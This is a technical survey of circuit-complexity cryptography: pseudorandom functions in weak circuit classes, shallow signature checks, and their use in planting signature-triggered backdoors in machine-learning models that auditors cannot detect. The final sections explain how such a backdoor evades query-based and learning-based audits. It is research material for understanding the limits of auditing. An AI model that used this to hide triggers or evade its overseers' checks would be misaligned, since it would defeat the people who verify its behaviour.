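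*Agnostic Learning from Tolerant Natural Proofs*, by Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues, extends the method to functions that are only close to the class, provided the test also recognizes such functions. This is useful if, for example, a model follows a simple rule with a few exceptions.

Both algorithms require chosen queries and uniform inputs. *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (Karchmer, 2023) gives evidence that natural proofs do not always lead to algorithms that learn from random examples drawn from arbitrary distributions. Nisan's lower bound for depth-2 circuits with a majority gate over threshold gates is natural and holds up to exponential size. Yet Klivans and Sherstov proved that such circuits are hard to learn from such examples if certain lattice problems are hard. The results for AC0[p] therefore do not rule out weak pseudorandom functions in that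 class.

The number of queries is also hard to reduce. A random polynomial of degree k modulo 2 takes independent, uniformly random values on any set of fewer than 2^(k+1) points, so distinguishing it from a random function takes at least 2^(k+1) queries. The known test for AC0[2] relies on low degree, where k is a power of log n, so it needs a quasi-polynomial number of queries. Ball and colleagues prove that a learner of the type Carmosino and colleagues designed cannot avoid making this many queries, because it must run the test on the generator's output. They add that nobody has found a fundamentally different natural proof against AC0[p] in the 35 years since the original one.

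### Hard functions of a few bits

A small circuit can compute functions of a few of its n input bits that would be too hard for it on all n. The shrunken-key argument uses this to place cryptography in weak classes. It starts with a pseudorandom function in TC0 that, with a κ-bit key, withstands attacks running for 2^(κ^c) steps, and shortens the key and input to m = (log n)^a bits. An attack then takes 2^((log n)^(ac)) steps, which exceeds every polynomial in n if ac is greater than 1.

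The function still uses majority gates, but now with few inputs. An AC0 circuit of depth d can compute the majority of m bits with about 2^(m^(1/(d−1))) gates, ignoring constants. For n = 2^20 and m = 20³ = 8,000, a depth-4 circuit needs about 2^20 gates, which equals n. A polynomial-size AC0 circuit can therefore compute a constant number of layers of these majority gates. However, an attacker can try all 2^m keys, so the security is at most quasi-polynomial in n.

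Kharitonov used the argument in *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* (1993) to show that the learning algorithm for AC0 is close to the best possible. He started from a generator by Blum, Blum and Shub that repeatedly squares a number modulo N, the product of two secret primes. With N = 77 and starting value 4, it produces 4, 16, 25, 9 and then 4 again. Each number contributes one bit, which in this version is the parity of a fixed random subset of its binary digits. Anyone who knows the factors of N can compute the i-th number without computing all the earlier ones, so a shallow circuit with suitable stored constants can compute any single bit.

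The function to be learned maps an n-bit number i to bit number i mod 2^k of the generator. Kharitonov assumed that factoring m-bit numbers takes about 2^(m^ε) steps for some ε > 0, and reduced the length of N to a power of log n bits. It follows that, for some β > 0 and every large enough depth d, learning depth-d AC0 circuits takes about 2^((log n)^(βd)) steps. This holds even when inputs are uniform, the learner can choose its queries, and its predictions need only be slightly better than chance. The algorithm of Linial and colleagues takes at most 2^(c·(log n)^(d+1)) steps. In both bounds, the exponent of log n grows linearly with d, so no single quasi-polynomial bound can cover all of AC0. Arunachalam and colleagues similarly shrink a lattice problem to obtain their bound for quantum learners.

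Kharitonov's function is hard to predict but easy to distinguish from a random function. If k = 400 of a million input bits affect the output, flipping a random bit has a 0.04% chance of hitting one of them, so the two-query test can tell the two apart almost immediately. An auditor could therefore establish that some simple circuit computes a model's errors and still be unable to predict them.

The two-query test needs chosen inputs, so AC0 may still contain weak pseudorandom functions, which only have to look random on random inputs. Applebaum and Raykov proposed one in 2016, based on Goldreich's one-way function. Its security is quasi-polynomial, and the AC0 learning algorithm rules out stronger security for any weak pseudorandom function in AC0.

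With counting gates, the argument also gives strong pseudorandom functions. Viola's 2013 construction, as Ball and colleagues describe it, computes f_s(h_t(x)), where h_t is a keyed hash function that compresses the n-bit input to polylog(n) bits and f_s is a TC0 function with a shortened key. In AC0[2], each hash bit can be the parity of a random subset of the input bits. Flipping one input bit then changes about half of the hash bits, so the two-query test fails. With a 400-bit hash, the probability that any two of 2^30 different queries collide is at most 2^(−341), so collisions are not a problem either.

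If factoring, decisional Diffie-Hellman or learning with errors is subexponentially hard, AC0[p] contains strong pseudorandom functions that are secure against every polynomial-time attacker. According to Ball and colleagues, Viola showed that AC0 with only a constant number of added parity or majority gates contains no strong pseudorandom function.

### Parity gates at the bottom

Raising the security above quasi-polynomial requires a function with a full-length key. Akavia, Bogdanov and colleagues, in *Candidate Weak Pseudorandom Functions in AC0 ◦ MOD2*, proposed a weak pseudorandom function of this kind in 2014. The class in the title consists of AC0 circuits whose inputs are parities of the original input bits. Their function is

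F_A(x) = TRIBES(y) ⊕ z, where (y, z) = Ax modulo 2.

The key A is a random square matrix of bits, z is a single bit, and ⊕ is addition modulo 2. TRIBES divides y into blocks and outputs 1 if at least one block is all 1s. With 22 blocks of 5 bits, it outputs 1 on 50.3% of inputs. The secret matrix hides which parities correlate with the output, and TRIBES is hard to approximate by polynomials of very low degree. Adding z makes the output exactly balanced.

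An attacker who can choose queries can distinguish the function from a random one. On the all-zero input it always outputs 0. Another attack queries three random inputs and their sum modulo 2, then adds the four outputs modulo 2. For a random function, the result is 0 half the time. If the function's outputs are written as 1 and −1, the bias is the sum of the fourth powers of its Fourier coefficients. With 22 blocks of 5 bits and an invertible A, the bias is about 0.0007, so the attack needs a few million repetitions.

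Akavia and colleagues conjecture that every function in this class has a Fourier coefficient of at least 2^(−(log n)^c) for some constant c. They prove it when the circuit above the parities is a DNF of polynomial size, and when the parities are chosen at random. If the conjecture is true, an attacker who chooses the queries can always distinguish such functions from random ones in quasi-polynomial time. Random examples would also be enough if the attacker could efficiently solve learning parity with noise, the problem of finding a secret parity from random examples with some wrong labels.

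In 2017, Bogdanov and Rosen found an attack on the candidate itself that uses only random examples. Suppose the first block of y is y₁, …, y₅, and let G = y₁y₂y₃y₄y₅z. Whenever G is 1, both TRIBES and z are 1, so F_A outputs 0. Thus G is 0 wherever F_A is 1. Since A is linear, G is a polynomial of degree at most 6 in the bits of x. The attacker doesn't know A, but can collect inputs on which F_A outputs 1 and look for a low-degree polynomial that is 0 on all of them. Each such input gives a linear equation in the polynomial's coefficients. With enough equations from a random function, the only solution is the zero polynomial.

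In this example, x has 111 bits and the polynomial has about 2.4 billion coefficients, so the attacker needs at least that many equations. In general, the block length is about log n, and the attack takes about n^(log n) steps. The attack breaks the claim of subexponential security when the attacker has many examples. The attack does not work with fewer examples, and Ball and colleagues still consider the function plausible in that case.

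In 2021, Boyle and colleagues proposed two candidate weak pseudorandom functions in AC0[2] that plausibly have subexponential security. Neither is secure against chosen queries, because one has large Fourier coefficients and the other is a polynomial with so few terms that known algorithms can learn it.

### A candidate for auditors with few queries

Ball and colleagues adapted the 2014 function to chosen queries. Their key consists of a random invertible N × N matrix A of bits and a random vector b of N bits. The function is

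F(x) = TRIBES(y₁) ⊕ TRIBES(y₂) ⊕ … ⊕ TRIBES(y_ℓ), where (y₁, …, y_ℓ) = Ax ⊕ b.

Not counting the parities that compute Ax ⊕ b, the circuit has depth 3, with a layer of ANDs, then a layer of ORs, then one parity gate. For security parameter λ, it uses ℓ = λ copies of TRIBES with λ input bits each, so N = λ² and the key has κ = λ⁴ + λ² bits. For λ = 128, the input has 16,384 bits and the key is about 34 megabytes. A structured matrix would reduce the key to N bits, up to logarithmic factors, if learning parity with noise is subexponentially hard.

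The vector b makes the output on the all-zero input unpredictable. Adding many copies of TRIBES removes the large Fourier coefficients, because the coefficients of independent copies multiply. In the four-query attack, a bias of 0.0007 for one copy becomes 0.0007^128 for 128 copies, which is less than 2^(−1300).

The conjecture is that, for some constant c > 0, no attacker with running time T = 2^(κ^c) and κ^((log κ)^c) chosen queries has an advantage above 1/T. Ball and colleagues think any c below 1/4 may be possible. For λ = 128, they say their results are consistent with a success probability of at most 2^(−128) for an attacker who runs for 2^128 steps and makes 2^30 chosen queries. They present this as an illustration, not a concrete security estimate.

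In support of the conjecture, they prove that several attacks fail:

- No Fourier coefficient is larger than about 2^(−λ), so algorithms that search for large coefficients find nothing.
- Adding the outputs on random inputs and on the sum of those inputs gives a bias that is exponentially small in λ. So does an adaptive version that keeps only inputs with output 0 before querying their sum.
- Bogdanov and Rosen's attack would need a polynomial of degree λ, because one block of 1s now determines only one of the λ terms in the sum.
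- For most keys, the function has almost no correlation with any member of a fixed family of functions, even if the family is exponentially large.
- Written as a polynomial modulo 2, the function has a huge number of terms on average over the keys, which should defeat algorithms for sparse polynomials. Ball and colleagues have not proved this for most keys.

One attack succeeds with enough queries. Each copy of TRIBES is a polynomial modulo 2 of degree λ, so F is too. When λ = 128, the values of F add up to 0 modulo 2 over any 129-dimensional subspace of inputs. Checking this takes 2^129 queries, far more than the 2^30 in the illustration.

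The security of F is still a conjecture, and no one has proved it from the hardness of factoring, a lattice problem or any other well-studied problem. Ball and colleagues could not rule out all linear tests, in which the attacker fixes the queries in advance and checks whether the sum of the outputs is biased. Their bound on approximation by polynomials is also weak, because it covers only degrees up to about log λ. The 2014 candidate had similar supporting results, but three years later someone found an attack that those results did not cover.

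In 2016, Yu and Steinberger constructed a pseudorandom function with a security reduction from learning parity with noise. It falls just outside AC0[2] because its depth must grow with n, though the growth can be arbitrarily slow. At constant depth, it is secure against only a fixed polynomial number of queries.

Ball and colleagues construct one fixed function in AC0[2] that is a strong pseudorandom function against polynomial-time attackers if the class contains any, so cryptanalysts could also concentrate on that function. It runs a growing list of candidate programs, each with its own key, and adds their outputs modulo 2. The sum looks random if any one of the outputs does.

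### Counting modulo 6

All the attacks on AC0[p] depend on p being prime. A gate that counts modulo 6 can count modulo 2 if each wire enters it three times, and modulo 3 if each wire enters it twice. Parity has degree 1 modulo 2 but no good low-degree approximation modulo 3, and counting modulo 3 has no good low-degree approximation modulo 2. The approximation theorem therefore does not apply to a circuit that alternates between the two kinds of counting.

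In 2018, Boneh and colleagues proposed a strong pseudorandom function that can be computed in constant depth using only modulo-6 gates and gates with a bounded number of inputs. They conjecture that it is exponentially secure, but this candidate also lacks a security reduction. Chen and colleagues (2025) define a related problem, learning with alternating moduli, and show that it is as hard as learning with errors for certain large moduli. Their result does not cover the small moduli 2 and 3 used in the 2018 candidate.

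The candidate lies in ACC0, which allows counting gates for any fixed modulus. Oliveira and Santhanam call it a major open problem whether any nontrivial learning algorithm exists for classes beyond AC0[p]. They prove that if an algorithm that chooses its queries can learn polynomial-size ACC0 circuits faster than 2^n steps by more than any polynomial factor, then these circuits are learnable in subexponential time. If the same saving is possible for ACC0 circuits of subexponential size, then polynomial-size ones are learnable in quasi-polynomial time. They also prove that either ACC0 contains pseudorandom functions secure against subexponential-size circuits, or subexponential-size circuits can learn ACC0, but nobody knows which is true.

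| Class and access | Best attack | Best candidate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0, chosen queries | two queries | none possible | none needed |
| AC0, random examples | low-degree learning, quasi-polynomial time | Applebaum and Raykov, quasi-polynomial security | Goldreich's one-way function |
| AC0 on top of parities, chosen queries | search for large Fourier coefficients, conjectured to work in quasi-polynomial time | none with subexponential security | the attack depends on the Fourier conjecture |
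| AC0[2], random examples | no general attack in quasi-polynomial time known | Boyle and colleagues, or the sum of TRIBES functions, subexponential security | security of the candidate itself |
| AC0[p], quasi-polynomially many chosen queries | learning in quasi-polynomial time | Viola, quasi-polynomial security | subexponential hardness of factoring, Diffie-Hellman or learning with errors |
| AC0[2], fewer chosen queries than the low-degree test needs | no general subexponential-time attack known | sum of TRIBES functions, subexponential security | security of the candidate itself |
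| ACC0, chosen queries | no nontrivial learner known | Boneh and colleagues, exponential security | security of the candidate itself |
| TC0, chosen queries | no nontrivial learner known | number-theoretic and lattice functions, subexponential security | subexponential hardness of factoring, Diffie-Hellman or learning with errors |

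## How small a circuit can check a signature

A model that uses a pseudorandom function to spread out its errors has to compute that function, and AC0 circuits can't do that if the function must withstand chosen queries. Reacting to a signature is easier because the signature is already in the input and the model only has to check it. If one-way functions exist, a 3-CNF (a CNF with at most three literals per clause) can do this check.

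### The three algorithms and the forger

A digital signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms:

- Key generation draws a random pair of keys, the secret signing key sk and the public verification key vk.
- Signing takes sk and a message m, and returns a signature σ.
- Checking takes vk, m and σ, and either accepts or rejects. It accepts every signature that the signing algorithm makes with the matching key.

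Only the signature check has to fit in the model. Key generation and signing run on another machine, which can use circuits of any depth and never has to reveal sk. Since vk is public and fixed, whoever builds the model can write it into the circuit as constants. So the only circuit class that matters is that of the function that takes m and σ as input and outputs 1 if the check accepts.

Security is again defined by a game. A forger receives vk and may ask for signatures on messages of its choice, picking each message after seeing the earlier signatures. It wins if it produces an accepted signature on a message it never asked about. The scheme is unforgeable if every efficient forger wins with negligible probability.

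Under strong unforgeability, a forger also wins by finding a new signature on an already signed message. Suppose an unforgeable scheme is changed to add one bit to every signature, and the check ignores that bit. A forger still can't sign a new message, but can flip the extra bit of an existing signature to get a second valid one. In a backdoored model, this second signature would be a new trigger, so *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* requires the strong version. The paper cites a theorem of Naor and Yung and of Rompel that strongly unforgeable schemes exist if one-way functions do.

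### Passwords, hashed passwords and signatures

The same problem arose in computer logins long before machine learning. *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication* (Lamport, 1981) considers an intruder who can read the system's data and eavesdrop on the user's connection. For a check inside a circuit, reading the data corresponds to reading the circuit, and eavesdropping corresponds to seeing an input that the check accepts. The table compares how three checks hold up against each attack. In each row, f is a one-way function and s is a random secret string.

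| Check | What a reader of the circuit learns | What someone who sees one accepted input learns |
|---|---|---|
| Is the string equal to s? | s, and so every accepted input | s, which works with any message |
| Does f map the string to f(s)? | f(s), from which finding s is infeasible | s, which works with any message |
| Is σ a valid signature on m? | vk, which is enough to check signatures but not to make them | one signature, which works only with its own message |

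An eavesdropper can still replay the pair (m, σ), but cannot attach σ to another message.

### Lamport's one-time scheme

A simple signature scheme needs only a one-way function. In his note on *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function*, Lamport recalls proposing such a scheme around 1975, as soon as Whitfield Diffie described the problem to him. It needed perhaps 64 bits of published key to sign a single bit. Diffie and Hellman mentioned the idea in their 1976 paper on public-key cryptography.

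For a 256-bit message and a one-way function f that maps 256 bits to 256 bits, the scheme works as follows:

1. Draw two random 256-bit strings for each position i in the message, s(i,0) and s(i,1). These 512 strings are the signing key.
2. Publish f of every string. The verification key is 512 × 32 = 16,384 bytes long.
3. To sign a message, reveal s(i,0) wherever bit i is 0 and s(i,1) wherever it is 1. The signature is 256 × 32 = 8,192 bytes long.
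4. To check a signature, apply f to each of its 256 strings and compare the result with the published value for that position and message bit. Accept if all 256 comparisons succeed.

The check is an AND of 256 comparisons, each of which needs little circuitry once f has been computed. At each position, the message bit selects one of two published strings. Both strings are constants, so each bit of the selected string is 0, 1, the message bit or its negation. Apart from computing f, the check is therefore an AND of 65,536 tests, each on one output bit of f and one message bit.

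A forger who has seen one signature must reveal at least one string that the signer kept secret, because any other message differs from the signed one in at least one bit. This gives a proof of security. Suppose a forger succeeds with probability ε, and someone wants to invert f on y = f(x) for a random x. They generate a key as usual but replace one of the 512 published values, chosen at random, with y. The forger cannot tell which value was planted. With probability at least 1/512, the planted value is at a position where the forged message differs from the signed one and corresponds to the forged message's bit. Signing then did not require x, and a successful forgery contains a string that f maps to y, so the inversion succeeds with probability at least ε/512. If no one can invert f with probability above 2^(−100), no one can forge with probability above 2^(−91).

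If f is also one-to-one, each message has exactly one valid signature, so the scheme is strongly unforgeable for one message. If f is not one-to-one, someone holding a signature might find a different string with the same value under f, which would also be a valid signature for that message.

A second signature breaks the scheme. Suppose the signer signs the three-bit messages 101 and 011. The two signatures together reveal both strings at positions 1 and 2 and one string at position 3, so anyone can combine them to sign 001 and 111 as well. In general, signatures on two messages that differ in d positions let anyone sign 2^d messages. Two random 256-bit messages differ in about 128 positions. If the two messages are bitwise opposites, their signatures let anyone sign every message.

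Merkle's hash tree, from the late 1970s, combines many one-time keys under a single short key. With 1,024 one-time keys, the signer hashes each verification key to 32 bytes, then hashes the results in pairs for ten rounds and publishes only the last value. Each signature must also include the one-time verification key and ten neighboring hashes, which brings it to 24,896 bytes. The signer must track which keys have been used. The check becomes deeper because it must compute the ten hashes on the path to the published value in sequence.

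The signer can remove that chain by adding the value after each round to the signature, which makes it about 320 bytes longer. The verifier can then check all ten rounds at once, because checking one round no longer requires computing the one before it. The signer can also include the value of every gate in the circuit, so that the verifier can check them all at once.

### Putting the computation into the signature

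Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use this idea to convert any signature scheme into one with a very shallow check. The new signature contains the old signature σ and the value of every gate when the old check runs on m and σ. The new check tests whether each gate's value is correct given its inputs, and whether the final value is 1. Each test involves only a few bits, and one large AND combines the results. They attribute the idea to the Cook-Levin theorem, which shows that satisfiability is NP-complete. They only sketch the conversion, but the details are easy to derive.

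Suppose an AND gate has inputs a and b, and the transcript gives its output as c. Three clauses force c to be right:

| Clause | Values of a, b, c that make it false |
|---|---|
| NOT c OR a | 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1 |
| NOT c OR b | 0, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 1 |
| c OR NOT a OR NOT b | 1, 1, 0 |

The four remaining combinations are exactly those in which c equals a AND b. An OR gate needs the clauses (c OR NOT a), (c OR NOT b) and (NOT c OR a OR b). A NOT gate with input a needs (a OR c) and (NOT a OR NOT c). One last clause contains only the output gate's value. No clause has more than three literals, so the new check is a 3-CNF. If the old check has G gates of these kinds, the new one has at most 3G + 1 clauses.

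A false transcript violates some clause. Suppose the old check computes w₁ = x₁ AND x₂ and then w₂ = w₁ AND x₃, and accepts if w₂ = 1. On input 110, the true values are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which violate the clause requiring w₂ = 1. Writing w₂ = 1 satisfies that clause but violates (NOT w₂ OR x₃). In general, the values in an accepted transcript must be correct at the first gate, then at the next, and so on up to the output. The old check must therefore accept the old signature inside.

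The new scheme is unforgeable if the old one is. Suppose a forger can break the new scheme. An attacker on the old scheme can run this forger and answer its signature requests by getting old signatures and adding the transcripts, which requires no key other than vk. When the forger produces a new-style signature on a new message, deleting the transcript leaves a valid old signature on that message. This attack succeeds with the same probability as the forger and takes only slightly longer.

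The new scheme is also strongly unforgeable if the original is, because the check is deterministic. Each message and signature from the original scheme have only one correct transcript, so nobody can make a second signature by changing the transcript alone. Any new accepted signature on a message that was already signed must contain a new signature from the original scheme, which that scheme's strong unforgeability rules out. If the check used random bits, several transcripts could be correct for the same signature, and this argument would fail.

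### The cost in length

The new signature is about as long as a transcript of the old check's computation. Suppose that computing f once takes 100,000 gates. Lamport's check computes f 256 times, which takes 25.6 million gates. At one bit per gate, the transcript is 3.2 million bytes long, about 390 times the length of the original signature. The model's input must hold the whole signature, and a 1,000-bit input is too short for either version.

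Recording fewer values shortens the signature but makes the tests larger. If the signer records only every third layer of a circuit with two-input gates, each recorded value depends on at most eight values from the previous recorded layer. Each test then involves at most nine bits and can be written as at most 256 clauses of up to nine literals each. The transcript shrinks to about a third if the layers have similar sizes, and the check is still a CNF.

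Lengthening the signature by a polynomial factor only slightly weakens its asymptotic security. For example, suppose a scheme with security parameter κ has lengthened signatures of κ³ bits, and forging them takes more than 2^(κ^(1/2)) steps. A model with n input bits can use κ of about n^(1/3), so forging takes more than about 2^(n^(1/6)) steps, which is still subexponential security. Weak pseudorandom functions in AC0, by contrast, can have at most quasi-polynomial security.

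A signature scheme doesn't need a transcript if its check is already shallow. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that neural networks of depth 4 can compute the checks for certain lattice-based signature schemes.

### Signing and checking with local functions

The tests in the new check are NC0 functions, meaning each depends on a fixed number of bits. Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz (2006) had already shown in *Cryptography in NC0* that if a one-way function exists in NC1, or in a somewhat larger class, then there is also one in which every output bit depends on at most four input bits.

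Their method is randomized encoding. It replaces a function f(x) with a function of x and some random bits r, whose output reveals f(x) and nothing else about x. Parity gives the simplest example. To encode the parity of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, draw random bits r₁, r₂ and r₃, and output

x₁ ⊕ r₁, r₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ r₂, r₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ r₃, r₃ ⊕ x₄.

For x = 1011 and r = 101, the outputs are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Adding them modulo 2 cancels the random bits and gives 1, the parity of 1011. Apart from having this fixed sum, the outputs are uniformly random. Each output depends on at most three bits, although the parity depends on all of x. An algorithm that inverts the encoding would also invert the original function, so the encoding of a one-way function is one-way.

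Signing works in the same way. The signer publishes an encoding of the old signature, and the check decodes it and then runs the old check. *Computationally Private Randomizing Polynomials and Their Applications* (2006) proves that signing is possible with each output bit depending on at most four input bits, if there is a sufficiently simple pseudorandom generator that stretches its input by even one bit. Such a generator exists under common assumptions about factoring, discrete logarithms or lattices.

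Encoding makes signing shallower but gives the check extra work, since it has to decode. A transcript makes checking shallower, and the extra work falls on the signer. Only the check matters for a backdoored model, so the transcript is more useful.

The encoded one-way functions can still help with checking. If every output bit of f depends on four input bits, each test in Lamport's check depends on at most five bits, four from the signature and one from the message. The check is then a CNF with at most five literals per clause and needs no transcript. However, the encoding lengthens the inputs and outputs of f, and the scheme can still sign only once.

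The large AND at the top is unavoidable. Applebaum and colleagues observe this for commitments, in which a sender fixes a secret value and reveals it later. The receiver's check cannot be in NC0, because a cheating sender could guess the few bits that affect it, so they conclude that an AND of NC0 tests is the best possible. The same reasoning applies to signatures, since a forger can try all 2^k settings if a check depends on only k bits.

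### Checks that are too simple

The definition of a forgery limits how simple the check can be. The forger knows the circuit, including vk. Any input that makes the circuit output 1 contains a message with a valid signature, so a forger who finds one without requesting any signatures has forged a signature. If the search still works after the forger fixes the message bits, the forger can sign any message. An unforgeable scheme therefore cannot use a check from a circuit class where it is easy to find an accepted input given the circuit's description.

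This is a derivation, not a quoted theorem. Applebaum and colleagues report a closely related result, that no function whose output bits each depend on two input bits is one-way, because inverting it amounts to satisfying a 2-CNF formula, which is easy.

The argument rules out several familiar kinds of function. For each kind, the table shows how a forger finds a signature for a chosen message m, assuming the function's description has polynomial size.

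| Form of the check | How to find an accepted signature for m |
|---|---|
| 2-CNF | Set a bit, follow the values it forces, and try the other value if they conflict |
| DNF | Pick a term that is compatible with m and make all its literals true |
| Decision tree | Follow a path that is compatible with m to a leaf that accepts |
| Single linear threshold | Set a signature bit to 1 exactly when its weight is positive |
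| AND of parities | Solve a system of linear equations modulo 2 |

The method for 2-CNFs is fast because it never has to undo a successful choice. When one literal in a two-literal clause becomes false, the other must be true. Once the forced values stop spreading without a conflict, every clause containing a set variable is already true, and the remaining clauses are unaffected. This fails with three literals per clause, because making one literal false leaves a choice between the other two.

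The last row shows that this limit does not follow the chain from AC0 to TC0. A 3-CNF is enough to check a signature, but an AND of parities is useless for this, even though AC0 circuits cannot compute parities of many bits. This is because finding an accepted input is a different problem from computing the function.

A single linear threshold compares a weighted sum of the input bits with a fixed number. One threshold is too weak, but an AND of two is enough. This too is a derivation, and it starts from the transcript. Write the old check with AND and NOT gates. For each gate c = a AND b, add one more bit to the signature, d = a XOR b. Then

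a + b = 2c + d,

and this equation determines both c and d. A negated input is 1 − a, so NOT gates need no equations of their own. Now multiply the equation for gate number g by 4^g and add up all the equations. At each gate, a + b − 2c − d is between −3 and 2, so contributions from different gates cannot cancel, and the two sides of the sum are equal only if every gate is correct. Two thresholds can test for equality, one checking that the left side is at least as large as the right and the other that it is at most as large. The weights are enormous, with about two binary digits for every gate in the old check.

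Signatures require hard satisfiability problems, but these may not be enough. Satisfying 3-CNFs is NP-complete, so some formulas are hard if P and NP differ. A signature scheme needs formulas that are hard for nearly every random key and message, and a signer who can solve them. One-way functions, if they exist, provide both. No efficient algorithm can then satisfy the 3-CNFs that come from the transcript, because such an algorithm would break the original scheme.

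### Why signatures need less than pseudorandom functions

Unlike a strong pseudorandom function, a signature check does not have to look random. It outputs 0 on almost every input that does not come from the signer, so a few queries can distinguish it from a random function. Distinguishing the two does not help a forger, who needs one of the rare inputs on which the check outputs 1.

A circuit that computes a pseudorandom function contains the secret key, but one that checks signatures contains only public information. The signer may use a pseudorandom function to produce signatures, and Applebaum and colleagues note that the standard constructions do. The circuit for that function can be as deep as necessary, because it never has to run inside the model.

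| | Strong pseudorandom function | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Provably too weak | AC0 | NC0, 2-CNFs, DNFs, decision trees, single linear thresholds |
| Simple class that is enough | AC0[2], against polynomial-time attackers | 3-CNFs |
| Assumption for that class | subexponential hardness of factoring, decisional Diffie-Hellman or learning with errors | any one-way function |

The transcript works with any signature scheme, and signature schemes need only a one-way function. The tree construction of pseudorandom functions also needs only a one-way function, but its depth grows with the input length. The constant-depth constructions rely on particular problems, such as factoring, Diffie-Hellman and lattice problems. If someone broke all of these but a one-way function remained secure, a 3-CNF could still check signatures, while the known arguments for pseudorandom functions in TC0 that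 rest on those problems would fail.

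## Backdoors triggered by a signature

A model that contains a signature check can behave normally on every input that anyone without the signing key can produce, while still letting the key holder control its output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that if one-way functions exist, every training algorithm has a backdoor of this kind that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The proof requires only that the model can contain the check, and a 3-CNF is enough for that.

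### The backdoored function

Let h be a clean model that maps d input bits to a number between −1 and 1. Split the input into three parts, (w, y, σ), where σ has n bits, the length of a signature, y is a single bit and w is everything else. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key sk, while h̃ contains only the public verification key vk. To get the output 1, the key holder sets y = 0, signs (w, 0) and replaces σ with the signature. To get −1, the key holder does the same with y = 1. This changes at most n + 1 bits and leaves w unchanged.

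The paper's running example is a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest provider. The provider can sell applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. Each signature covers the rest of the application, so one customer's changes do not work for another.

### Why queries do not reveal it

Suppose an auditor A can query either h or h̃. Both models give the same answers until a query contains a valid signature, so

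|Pr[A^h = 1] − Pr[A^h̃ = 1]| ≤ Pr[A, while querying h, sends an input with a valid signature].

A forger can exploit the event on the right. It receives vk, trains a clean model h, runs A and answers A's queries with h. It also checks each query with vk and outputs the first one that contains a valid signature. The forger never asks for a signature itself, so any such query is a forgery. If no forger with roughly A's running time succeeds with probability above 2^(−100), then A's advantage is at most 2^(−100). (A forger that cannot sample the training data can carry a fixed h in its code, if the scheme is secure against nonuniform forgers.)

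The same argument covers an auditor who reads the full description of h̃ and looks for an input on which it differs from h. Apart from h, the description contains only vk, which the forger also has. The argument also shows that the backdoor hardly affects accuracy. If inputs from the data distribution contained valid signatures with noticeable probability, one could forge signatures by sampling data.

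The theorem implies that no efficient procedure can certify through queries that a classifier is robust, meaning that no small change to an input flips its output. Such a procedure would have to accept a robust h and reject its backdoored version h̃, in which every input can be changed slightly to trigger the backdoor. It would then distinguish h from h̃, which the theorem rules out.

### Why seeing triggers does not help

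To break non-replicability, an observer must find two nearby inputs that h̃ classifies differently, and neither may be a trigger it has collected. (The paper's formal condition applies this ban only to the second input of the pair. Taken literally, that would let the observer submit a collected trigger followed by the input it came from, so the ban has to cover both.)

If either input contained a valid signature, the observer would have produced a new message-signature pair, which strong unforgeability rules out except with negligible probability. The model h̃ therefore gives the same outputs as h on both inputs, so the observer has only found an adversarial example that already existed in the clean model.

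An outsider who has seen no triggers can find one equally often:

1. Draw a new key pair, and replace vk in h̃ with the new verification key.
2. Run the observer on this modified model, and use the new signing key to make the triggers it requests.
3. Output the pair of inputs that the observer returns.

The observer cannot notice the replacement, because both key pairs come from the same distribution. The observer's two inputs contain no valid signature under either key, except with negligible probability, so they also work against the original h̃. If h has no adversarial examples, nobody without the signing key can feasibly make a new trigger, even after seeing thousands of existing ones.

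### What a model class needs

The theorem applies to a class of models that has three things:

- Room in the input. There must be more than n + 1 input bits, and changes to n + 1 of them must count as small.
- The check. Some circuit in the class must decide whether σ is valid.
- A way to combine the check with h. If V is the output of the check and all outputs are single bits, with 1 standing for −1, the combination is (V AND y) OR (NOT V AND h).

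The signature can need a lot of room in the input. The earlier example of a Lamport signature with its transcript has about 26 million bits. Geometry alone gives many classifiers adversarial examples at a distance of about √d, but √d reaches 26 million only when the input has more than 600 trillion bits. Schemes with shorter signatures need less room, and in theory n can be a small power of d.

AC0 meets the other two conditions. If h has an AC0 circuit of depth D, then h̃ has one of depth at most max(D, 2) + 2. The same formula works in AC0[p], TC0, NC1 and the class of polynomial-size circuits. DNFs, decision trees and single linear thresholds fail because they cannot compute an unforgeable signature check.

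3-CNFs can compute the signature check but cannot always combine it with h. A clause with three literals is false on an eighth of all inputs, so a 3-CNF that ever outputs 0 does so on at least an eighth of them and cannot output 0 only on triggers. But if h always outputs 0, the combination reduces to V AND y, which is still a 3-CNF and outputs 1 only on triggers. A 3-CNF loan model could therefore hide a backdoor that approves a chosen few applicants while rejecting everyone else.

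*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that there is a constant c such that any neural network of depth D with enough inputs has a backdoored version of depth max(c, D). The signature check runs in parallel with the original layers, so it adds depth only when the original network is shallower than the check. For certain lattice-based signatures, c is 4 in a network that mixes threshold and sine units. Sine units suit these schemes because a signature is a bit string that solves equations modulo a number q, and sine is periodic. The schemes are strongly unforgeable if short vectors are hard to find in the hardest lattices.

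### Why learning AC0 does not expose the trigger

If h is in AC0, so is h̃, and Linial and colleagues' algorithm can learn every AC0 function from random examples. This does not contradict the theorem, because the algorithm returns a function that is right on all but a fraction ε of random inputs, and triggers are a far smaller fraction of inputs than any ε it can achieve.

The simplest example is an AND of 128 bits that outputs 1 when the bits match a secret string and 0 otherwise. For a function with outputs 0 and 1, the squared Fourier coefficients add up to the fraction of inputs on which it outputs 1, which here is 2^(−128). This sum is spread evenly over 2^128 coefficients, each of magnitude 2^(−128). A learner that drops all of them and always predicts 0 is wrong on a 2^(−128) fraction of inputs.

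To predict the match correctly, the learner would need terms of degree up to 64. On the matching input, each term of the expansion contributes +2^(−128), so the terms up to degree k sum to the fraction of subsets of the 128 variables that have at most k members. The prediction switches from 0 to 1 when this sum passes 1/2, which first happens at k = 64. A 1,000-bit input has about 10^102 possible terms of degree at most 64.

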